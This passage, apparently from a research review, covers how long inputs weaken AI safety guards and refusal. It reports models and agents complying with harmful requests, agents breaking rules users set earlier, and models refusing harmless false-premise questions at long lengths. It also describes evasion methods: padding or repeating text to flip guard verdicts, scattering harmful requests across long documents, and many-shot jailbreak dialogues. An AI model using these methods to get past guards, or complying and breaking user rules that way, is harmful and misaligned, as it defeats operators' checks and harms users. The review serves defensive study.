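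In the other four configurations, the guards did worse on safe texts because many of their answers no longer fitted the required format. At the longest length, software could not parse 40% of WildGuard's answers, 36% of NemotronGuard V3's and about 7% of those from NemotronGuard V2 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. Chen and colleagues scored every unparseable answer as wrong, whichever label was right, so WildGuard's 0.1% partly reflects this scoring rule. An operator who blocks a text whenever the guard's answer is unreadable would block a good part of the long harmful texts and a similar part of the harmless ones.

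The passage's position also mattered. When guards judged prompts, they did best with the passage at the beginning or end. Recall was 7 points higher in those positions than in the middle at 256 words and 31 points higher at 16,384, although the end lost much of its advantage at 32,768 words. When guards judged a model's answers, they did best with the passage at the beginning at every length. On texts of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 words, three guards scored 38 to 44 points lower with the passage in the middle than at the ends. The table's figures understate the risk from someone who can choose where the passage goes, because they average over all five positions.

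### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler lengthens a text and shrinks the harmful passage's share of it, and either change could cause the misses. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects with a second set of 8,800 texts, which reached each length by repeating the harmful passage instead of adding filler. As the texts got longer, average recall across the 13 guards, with strict settings where there was a choice, fell from 76% to 25% with filler and from 85% to 68% with repetition.

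If repetition shows the effect of length alone, and the effects of length and dilution add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points lost with filler, and length for the other 18. The 18-point loss is an average over 13 guards, including some that handle long input badly for other reasons, such as a context window that is too short. It therefore need not conflict with the finding that repetition did not systematically reduce the guards' lean towards "unsafe", which came from only the six guards whose internal scores the researchers examined.

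Recall was also lower when the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. For prompts, it was 74% when the passage made up at least half of the words and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 20-word sentence in a 30,000-word document makes up only about 0.07%.

Harmful requests are unlikely to appear in Wikipedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 800 of the passages and three other kinds of filler, using six guards. Between the shortest and longest texts, recall fell from 69% to 27% in real chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% in computer code, and from 72% to 39% in Chinese Wikipedia text. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages, but drops of 33 to 41 points are too large to be due to chance. All three sets used the same passages, so the filler must explain why guards caught more of them in code than in conversation, even at 256 words. Harmful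 prose presumably stands out more in code.

### Finding toxic sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested models on a more demanding task than labelling a whole text. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, into numbered lists and asked three general-purpose open models to return the numbers of the sentences that were toxic, offensive or hateful. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral, with 128 random lists for each setting.

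As harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. This is dilution again, in models not trained as guards. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. In *LongGuard*, however, the end of a prompt was one of the better positions, so the weakest position seems to depend on the task and the model.

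The models were better at judging how much of a list was harmful than at identifying the harmful sentences. The share of sentences they flagged stayed close to the true share even as they flagged more of the wrong ones. This is mildly encouraging for a check that only has to flag the text as a whole, since it could detect harmful content without locating it. But harmful sentences made up at least 5% of every list, about 75 times the share of the single sentence in the 30,000-word document.

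Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave the models one sentence at a time. Recall was then very high, partly because the models flagged so much. In one dataset, where 11% of the comments were toxic, Llama caught 98% of the toxic comments but flagged 37% of all comments, so most of its flags were wrong. On two of the three datasets, Llama balanced misses against false alarms slightly better in short lists with few harmful sentences than it did on single sentences. Models may therefore lose some recall in longer text because they flag less readily, and splitting a text into single sentences would bring back the false alarms along with the recall.

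Subtle harm was harder to detect than explicit harm at any length, and better coverage would not close that gap. Given one sentence at a time from a balanced set, Qwen caught 89% of explicit hate speech and 69% of implicit hate speech. All three models were also worse at detecting implicit hate speech in lists of 1,500 tokens.

### Failures without dilution

Some guards stop flagging a harmful prompt when it is repeated many times, even though the text contains nothing else. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine lightweight guards, with 22 million to 596 million parameters, on 100 short malicious prompts and on longer texts that only repeated them. Five of the nine guards changed at least one verdict from malicious to benign. The share of prompts affected ranged from 8% to 92% across those five, and the first change came on average after several thousand tokens.

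The 92% figure is for the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta. It is a worst-case figure because He and colleagues counted a prompt if the verdict changed at any length they tried, and because they had selected prompts that this guard caught when they were short.

Dilution cannot explain these changes, since there was no harmless text to draw attention away. He and colleagues measured attention in one guard and found that repetition concentrated it on a few recurring tokens. They also suspect that some changes come from how some small guards represent the distance between tokens, which becomes coarse beyond the 512 tokens typical of their training. This second explanation is shaky because they inferred which guards use this method from the guards' behaviour. Also, one guard that never changed its verdict has the same basic architecture as Llama Prompt Guard 2, while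 another with a quite different architecture changed its verdict on 39% of the prompts.

The way an operator runs the guard may matter more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of prompt injection detectors, reports that Prompt Guard's documentation tells users to split long inputs into segments of 512 tokens. He and colleagues instead gave the guards each long input whole. Their original prompts were under 500 characters, so a full segment would normally contain at least one complete copy of the prompt. An operator who followed the documentation would therefore probably avoid most of these failures.

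*Overflip* also makes the *LongGuard* results harder to interpret. If repetition alone can impair a guard, some of the 18 points that Chen and colleagues' guards lost on repeated passages may be due to repetition rather than length. Most of their guards are much larger than those in *Overflip* and differ in design, so the effect may be smaller, but the control does not isolate length as cleanly as it seems to.

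The kind of filler can matter as much as the amount. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) placed the same injected instructions in a coherent harmless document and in neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters (about 100 words), a detector from the company ProtectAI gave the instructions an average attack probability of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. The instructions made up the same share of the text in both cases, so dilution alone can't explain the difference. Prompt Guard 2 failed to recognize the instructions in any condition, scoring them near zero throughout.

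She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied how retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) affects guards when no attacker is involved. In RAG, software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. Adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions changed the verdicts of five guards in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, in 24% of cases.

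Most of this damage came from the first document, and raising the number to ten added little for most guards. Dilution should get steadily worse as documents accumulate, so much of the effect at this scale probably comes from something else, such as the change in the prompt's format. She and colleagues found that related documents usually disturbed the guards slightly more than random ones. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, recall was 2 to 4 points higher in related filler. The differences are small in both studies and vary from guard to guard, so neither supports a general rule about which filler is safer.

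### When the answering model loses the request too

He and colleagues also tested whether an answering model could still understand the requests that got past the guard. They took 92 prompts that Prompt Guard 2 had caught in their original form and followed them through to GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Harmless padding got all 92 past the guard, while repetition got only 71 past. But GPT-4.1 Mini complied with 41 of the repeated prompts and only 28 of the padded ones, counting only prompts it had also complied with in their original form.

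Of the 63 padded prompts that GPT-4.1 Mini had accepted in their original form, it still accepted 28, misunderstood 23 and refused 12. Of the 46 repeated prompts that it had originally accepted, it misunderstood two and refused three. Both methods therefore misled the guard, but padding also often kept the answering model from understanding the request, which repetition rarely did.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern with smaller numbers. It accepted 13 repeated prompts both before and after, compared with 6 padded ones. (The paper's summary gives 33 instead of 13, but its detailed breakdown lists 33 as the number of repeated prompts the model refused both times.) These counts probably overstate the harm, because He and colleagues counted a response as acceptance even if the model carried out only part of the instructions.

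An operator should not rely on the answering model to overlook a harmful request that the guard has missed. GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B are small, older models, and a stronger one would presumably find the request in the padding more often. Upgrading the answering model while keeping the same guard could then lead to harmful answers to requests that the old model overlooked.

### From inserted passages to real traffic

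Almost all of this evidence comes from texts that researchers assembled. That matters little for the question of a guarantee, because a guard that catches a passage alone but misses it inside a long text can fail this way even if the text is artificial, and an attacker could assemble such a text too. Researchers can also attribute the failure to the filler because they control everything else. It is much harder to infer from these tests how often guards miss harmful content in ordinary use.

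In natural text, harm may not be confined to one passage. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on prompts that were long to begin with. This guard compares a model's activations at the last token with those from 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. Ronchetti measured the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability fell from 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000.

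The harmful subject ran throughout these prompts, even though the result looks like dilution. When Ronchetti applied a separate text-similarity method to pieces from the beginning, middle and end, each piece gave a score between 0.81 and 0.88. Much of the problem was that the guard's examples were all short, and longer examples alone raised its score on long prompts to 0.72. Insertion tests may exaggerate the danger of dilution for prompts like these, and they would not have revealed the problem with the examples.

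Natural text could also be harder than artificial text. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) warns that artificial tests may not reproduce the difficulty of a natural narrative, where the distracting material is coherent. Biswas's result also suggests this, since the coherent document hid an instruction that padding did not. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that their lists' lack of natural coherence may make the task easier.

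The share of unsafe texts differs too. It is 58% in *LongGuard*, while *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, found toxic content from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. This share does not affect recall, but it does affect the fraction of flags that are correct. At the longest length, PolyGuard catches half of the unsafe texts and wrongly flags 22% of the safe ones, so 76% of its flags in the benchmark are correct. If 8% of texts were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only 16% of its flags would be correct.

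The correct label for a long text can be unclear. *LongGuard* labels a whole text unsafe if any passage in it is unsafe. But long messages in real chat logs often contain pasted books, fiction or code. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that flags based on word lists were less precise on such messages, and its correction for them removed about a quarter of the flags for threats and insults. A guard that labels a novel containing a threat as safe may be right, but an insertion test would count this as a miss.

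Researchers have few natural long texts with reliable labels. For a realistic test, *AprielGuard* (2025) assembled 282 items resembling incident reports, long conversations and agent logs, but it too made them by inserting harmful content into harmless text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) used real messages from a gaming platform but split them into 50-line conversations, partly because models make poor use of material in the middle of long inputs. Splitting them was a sensible way to get better labels, but it meant that guards weren't tested on long inputs, where they are most likely to fail.

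## Experiments on refusal in long inputs

When a guard misses a harmful request in a long input, the answering model can still refuse it. If the model complies, it must have found the request. It remains unclear whether the surrounding text weakened the request's effect on the decision to refuse, or the model would have complied without that text.

### Stated and inferred requests

Fu and colleagues, who found that GPT-oss-20b could reconstruct scattered requests without refusing them, also tested 14 other models. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. In one condition, the input contained the request word for word, and in three others the model had to infer it from separate passages. They presented this material either alone or inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of book text.

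An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it scored 5, which meant that it fully carried out the original request. "Safe" answers therefore include refusals, answers that missed the point, and answers that contained some prohibited material but did not fully do what the user wanted. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for six of the models and the average for all 15. The columns for inferred requests show averages across the three conditions.

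| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 16,000 | Stated, 64,000 | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 16,000 | Inferred, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
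| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| All 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

Even without filler, the models responded safely to only 55% of the inferred requests, so long text cannot be the main cause of the failure. Adding 16,000 tokens of book text lowered that rate by 12 points, but increasing the text to 64,000 tokens lowered it by only one more point. If dilution steadily weakened refusal, the second increase should have had a larger effect.

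Results varied widely around the average, however. GPT-oss-120b lost 51 points between no filler and 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next gained 16. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose refusal of stated requests fell sharply. It carried out none of them when they stood alone and 45% at 64,000 tokens. It had evidently read those requests, so this may be a partial loss like the one Ni and Lao propose for cache eviction. But the experiment did not measure attention, and the book text may have affected the decision in some other way.

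The gap between stated and inferred requests also appears in larger and different samples. On all 520 AdvBench requests at 64,000 tokens, three models responded safely to an average of 97% of stated requests and 47% of inferred ones. The size of the gap depends on the requests, though. In a test of 100 requests from another collection, HarmBench, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 69% of inferred requests at 64,000 tokens, compared with 40% in the main test.

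### Whether the models had found the pieces

An unsafe answer shows that the model found and combined the passages, but a model may also answer safely because it failed to do so. Fu and colleagues ran their harmless control on GPT-oss-20b and two other models, which reconstructed 95% to 100% of the harmless tasks at every length when they had to combine passages. Most of these models' safe answers to inferred requests therefore probably weren't caused by a failure to reconstruct the request. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 tasks. Success with a harmless task also doesn't prove that the model processed the matching harmful task in the same way.

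Fu and colleagues checked whether the position of the passages explained their results by placing them in each of four regions of the text. The safety of GPT-oss-120b, the only model they tested this way, barely changed. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) and *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) report other tests in which the position of harmful material did change how often models refused, in ways that differed from model to model.

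In texts of up to 16,000 tokens, separating the passages made GPT-oss-120b less safe but had little effect on GPT-oss-20b. GPT-oss-120b was safe 86% of the time when the passages were adjacent and 68% when they were apart, whether they were spread over a quarter of the text or all of it. GPT-oss-20b was safe 72% to 74% of the time in every arrangement.

Some of the gap between stated and inferred requests may reflect how much of the answer the user supplies, rather than the need for inference. A stated request only names what the user wants, while the separate passages in an inferred request also contain some of the substance of the answer. A model can therefore get the worst score on an inferred request largely by combining what the user supplied, whereas a stated request requires it to provide the harmful content itself. A compliant answer to an inferred request may therefore give the user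 little new information.

### More reasoning and a reminder

GPT-oss-120b has three settings for how much it reasons in writing before it answers. On inferred requests without filler, it was safe 72% of the time at the lowest setting, 91% at the middle one and 92% at the highest. At 64,000 tokens, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. The long text lowered the rate by 60 percentage points at the lowest setting and 29 at the highest.

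The gain requires much more reasoning. GPT-oss-20b wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning at its lowest setting, 1,949 at the middle one and 3,884 at the highest. At 16,000 tokens, its safety on inferred requests rose from 7% to 60% and then to 76%, so the last 16 points took twice as much reasoning. Most of the improvement came from a drop in cases where the model assembled a request without identifying it as harmful. These fell by about 60 points, to 13.0% of the total. Cases where it gave a warning but still complied fell by about half, to 10.0%.

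Fu and colleagues suggest that assembling a request and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. That would explain, without dilution, why long text hurts more at low effort. Extra reasoning also helped a great deal at 64,000 tokens. This is evidence against severe dilution, because Bansal and colleagues proved that extra reasoning helps only if some step gives the relevant passage substantial weight.

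Adding a simple reminder to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) helped too. Fu and colleagues told models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Average safety on inferred requests rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1. These models could evidently recognize most of the harm when told to look for it. But refusals of harmless questions about sensitive subjects also rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, though they fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

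### Explicit instructions about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower safety even though its requests are explicit. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, each with an instruction and one or more web documents on a related subject, averaging 5,424 words. The instruction comes at the beginning or end of the input, and it might ask the model to rewrite a patient's symptoms so that a mild fever looks serious. Of the 16 models tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were safe in more than 55% of cases. The other 14 were safe in 12% to 53% of cases.

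The age of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, is not the main reason their results differ from Fu and colleagues', because GPT-4o mini appears in both studies. In Fu and colleagues' test with stated requests, it was 100% safe without filler and 97% safe at 64,000 tokens. In *LongSafety*, it was safe on 64% of the instructions alone and 37% with the documents. Most of the difference between the studies is therefore present without any long text.

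The two studies use different requests and different definitions of safety. Lu and colleagues had workers write three instructions for each set of documents and kept the one most likely to cause a safety problem. Their seven categories include biased opinions and sensitive political or religious topics. Models may have had less training to refuse these than the blatant requests in AdvBench. Lu and colleagues' judge labels each answer either safe or unsafe, whereas Fu and colleagues count partial compliance as safe.

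The scoring also exaggerates the effect of long documents. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. The short version needed only one safe answer. If the documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, the scoring alone would lower GPT-4o mini's 64% to 41%, close to the 37% observed. Two answers to the same instruction are unlikely to be independent, so the true distortion is probably smaller. The scoring also cannot explain the worst results, such as Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 74% to 13%, where the same calculation gives 55%.

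Lu and colleagues then varied the text that accompanied the instruction. All four models were least safe with related documents. Random words and unrelated documents of the same length had similar effects, and for the two GPT-4o models both were clearly less damaging than related documents. Dilution alone would not produce this pattern, since the models received the same amount of text each time. In a separate test of length, the safety of the GPT-4o models fell sharply over the first 500 words of related text and then changed little up to 8,000 words and beyond. Two Llama 3.1 models continued to become less safe as the text grew, which is compatible with dilution, although the added text was still partly about the harmful subject.

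An earlier benchmark with a similar name, *LongSafety* (2024), uses separate multiple-choice options to distinguish a model that failed to find the relevant passage from one that found it and ignored the harm. Lu and colleagues object that choosing an answer from a list does not show what a model would write.

### Refusals that may have nothing to do with harm

Long inputs can make agents less capable and cause them to fail at harmful tasks, so a low refusal rate does not always mean more harm. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of tasks such as fraud and disinformation that require several tool calls. They supplied step-by-step instructions so that planning ability would not limit the results, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens. They also ran harmless versions of the tasks.

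With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10%, but the main text gives it as about half the starting rate. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.

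DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat and its refusals fell slightly. This is more worrying than Grok's result because the agent remained capable while refusing less, though the effect reversed near the limit of its context window. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. The study covers few models and reached three of them through an outside provider, whose own filters might have caused some refusals.

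Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long inputs. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports this with tests on questions that contain a false premise. A model should correct the premise rather than refuse to answer, but Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. More refusals in long inputs therefore don't necessarily mean that a model detected more harm. They may be failures to answer the question, and researchers can detect this only if they also test harmless requests at the same length.

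### Rules overlooked in a visible history

Some actions are harmful only because they break a rule that the user gave earlier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that break such a rule even though compaction has not deleted the rule from their context. They call this failure GHOST. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to back up a file before deleting it, and later asks it to resume the task and delete the file.

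Each scenario had four versions, which combined a short or long history with a final request that did or did not repeat the rule. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation on other subjects. The table shows how often, in percent, each agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
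|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

A long history and a final request that didn't repeat the rule together raised GPT-5.5's violations twelvefold, though neither caused a problem alone. Shen and colleagues also counted the cases in which an agent completed the task either way, but safely only when the final request repeated the rule. For GPT-5.5, these made up 11.5% of all cases (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%).

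This is better evidence of content losing its influence than anything in Fu and colleagues' study. The agents usually obeyed the rule when the user repeated it, so they could recognize what it required, and no one was trying to deceive them. But it is also possible that, after a long digression, the agents remembered the rule and assumed it no longer applied. The histories were also short by current standards, so the results do not show what happens over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

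Shen and colleagues discuss dilution as an explanation for the violations, but they do not present their experiments as evidence that attention caused them. Adding text cannot increase the rule's share of the attention if the rule's part of the softmax sum does not grow and the rest does not shrink. But new text can also change the query and the keys, and therefore the scores, so the softmax formula alone does not prove that attention to the rule falls. To get from attention to behaviour, they also have to assume that less attention to a rule never makes a violation less likely.

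This is compatible with the dispersion theorem, which sets an upper bound on a passage's attention weight. The bound falls as the input gets longer, but the weight can rise or fall between any two lengths as long as it stays below the bound. At 6,000 tokens, the bound is too high to constrain attention heads as sharp as the sharpest ones Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma.

Even a small risk matters if an agent runs for long enough. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation never falls below some fixed level, whatever has happened before, violations accumulate at least as fast as false alarms do over independent chunks. At a 1% chance per opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 opportunities and approaches certainty as the number grows. A risk that keeps shrinking may not make a violation nearly certain, even if it never reaches zero.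 If the risk starts at one half and halves at each opportunity, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule.

Their own safeguard stores each rule when the user states it, adds it back to later requests where it applies, and checks proposed actions against it before they run. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 had no GHOST failures in five runs of the 103 scenarios, and Qwen3.5-4B's failure rate fell from 27.8% to 1.9%. With zero failures in 103 scenarios, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The check also depends on a language model to detect the rule and translate it correctly.

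Hostile users can also weaken refusals through persistence. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused, and the share of safe responses fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The models' earlier concessions stayed in the context and may have encouraged further ones, so the decline cannot be attributed to length alone.

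### Newer models

Newer models are not always safer in long inputs. In Fu and colleagues' test at 64,000 tokens, safety on inferred requests rose from 16% for GPT-4.1 to 61% for GPT-5.1 and 78% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Between the same two Flash models, safety on stated requests fell from 91% to 55%. Greater capability did not prevent agents from overlooking rules either. GPT-5.5 completed more tasks safely than any other model when the user repeated the rule after a long history, but its GHOST rate was higher than that of five of the other six models, with overlapping confidence intervals.

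More recent models seem to have improved on related problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request", the kind of harm that the models Fu and colleagues tested often failed to refuse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, the strongest models rarely lapsed after an initially safe response, while weaker models did so much more often.

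These results compare different models, not short and long versions of the same request. A newer model could score higher because it recognizes harm more reliably at any length, but its score might still fall by as many points as the older model's when someone surrounds the request with 64,000 tokens of text.

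## Experiments on many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting surrounds a harmful request with other harmful material, whereas most of the tests so far surround it with harmless text. The user writes a long imaginary dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end. A model that refuses the request when it appears alone may answer it after a few hundred of these question-and-answer pairs, called shots.

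*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts containing hundreds of examples, whereas earlier research had used only a handful. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which had about 70,000 tokens. The study also used yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, which date from 2023 and include GPT-4, give the undesirable answers.

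### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how probable a model made a particular harmful answer, as well as how often it complied. Probabilities reveal a change even while the model still refuses almost every time. With n examples in the prompt, the average over many requests followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less probable. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height (its intercept), which shows how improbable the harmful answer is with few examples. The exponent α sets its slope, which shows how quickly further examples make the answer more probable. If K is above zero, the curve flattens out and the harmful answer never becomes certain.

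Suppose that α is 0.5, K is zero and 100 examples raise the harmful answer to a dangerous probability. If safety training doubles C, the user needs 400 examples to reach the same probability. If training halves α instead, the user needs 10,000. Neither change protects the model at every prompt length, which would require α to be zero or K to be large enough.

Anthropic's safety training mainly raised the intercept, making harmful answers less probable at the start. Both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, left the slope about the same. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, this training had again raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says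 that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A delay could be enough if the context window is short. But the longest prompts used about 270 tokens per example, so a million-token window would hold about 3,700 examples, 14 times as many as Anil and colleagues tried. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper slopes, and that combining many-shot prompting with another attack could lower the intercept.

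The power law does not show when a model will comply. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B became steadily more probable as the number of examples grew, but the share of successful attacks stayed near zero over most of the range.

### Learning from the examples

One explanation is that the model learns a pattern from the examples and continues it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it requires no change to the model's weights. For instance, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless question-answering tests. If the same mechanism explains both results, the model does read the harmful request, but the examples override its judgment.

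*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) expresses this idea with Bayes' rule. Safety training gives the harmful mode of answering a low prior probability, λ. Each harmful example then adds evidence for that mode, and each harmless one counts against it:

log odds of the harmful mode = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + total evidence from the examples

Suppose, as an invented example, that training sets the odds at one to a million and each harmful example multiplies them by 1.1. The odds are even after 145 examples. Starting at one to a trillion only doubles the number of examples needed. Anil and colleagues cite a related theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023): if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, some long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

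The Bayesian account also implies that an example adds less evidence when it resembles earlier ones, which fits another result from Anil and colleagues. When they tried to elicit deceptive content, a mix of examples from every other harmful category worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. If only the length of the prompt mattered, the choice of categories should have made little difference.

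### Long text without harmful examples

The rival explanation is that refusal becomes less reliable as text accumulates, regardless of its content. Attention dilution could be one cause, since the dispersion theorem applies to any added text. If this explanation is right, harmless text should also weaken refusal.

Kim and colleagues tested many-shot prompting on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with material such as question-and-answer pairs, essays and placeholder text, and ended each prompt with one of 50 harmful requests. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusal at least as much as harmful ones. Repeating a single harmless pair also weakened refusal, as did meaningless placeholder text. Total length mattered more than the number of examples, since prompts built from 128 long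 examples and from 2,048 short ones gave similar patterns. Essays and placeholder text contain no examples of an assistant complying with a request, so learning from examples cannot explain their effect.

However, the main experiments put an instruction to ignore safety rules at the start of the prompt. With an ordinary instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, and attacks succeeded mainly near the 128,000-token limit. Most of the results therefore show that long text can help an override instruction succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying long text alone defeats refusal. The judge, GPT-4o, was also told to treat agreement as a likely sign of harm, so it may have counted some useless answers as successes.

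The effect also did not grow steadily with length. When the prompt consisted of questions and answers, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. Neither simple dilution nor the power law would produce that dip.

The results also varied between model families. Qwen2.5 models resisted repeated and meaningless text better than the Llama models did, although essays weakened the largest Qwen model's safety much more than harmful examples did. Before Llama-3.1-8B received instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, harmful examples weakened its safety and harmless ones did not, as the learning explanation predicts. After tuning, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had trained the model against many-shot prompts, which may have suppressed the learning effect without making refusal reliable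 in other long text.

### Varying the examples and the length separately

Adding harmful examples to a prompt also makes it longer, so either the harmful content or the added length could explain a rising success rate. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful and harmless examples in controlled numbers. They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, using up to 128 examples when varying the mix.

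Dai and Patel first fixed the total number of examples and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, while GPT-oss-20b rarely complied whatever the mix. They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones, which made the prompt longer. Compliance fell in Llama and Gemma, did not change detectably in OLMo, and rose very slightly in GPT-oss-20b. These results are mostly evidence against the idea that length itself weakens refusal.

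Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce Llama's and Gemma's role as helpful and harmless assistants. Attention dilution is another possible explanation, because the harmless examples also take attention away from the harmful ones. Dilution would then make the models safer, as it may have in *Overflip*, where padding kept GPT-4.1 Mini from understanding requests.

The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, putting the harmful ones last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The prompts had the same contents and length, so length cannot explain the difference.

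These results seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues, since harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B safer in one study and less safe in the other. The most obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues used an override instruction, while Dai and Patel presented their examples as ordinary earlier turns of a conversation. Training also matters. Harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests in an early version of OLMo that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, but this effect disappeared once the developers had trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. A model can therefore learn a general habit of complying from harmless examples, which might explain some of Kim and colleagues' results, though not those with essays or meaningless text.

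### Training that flattens the curve

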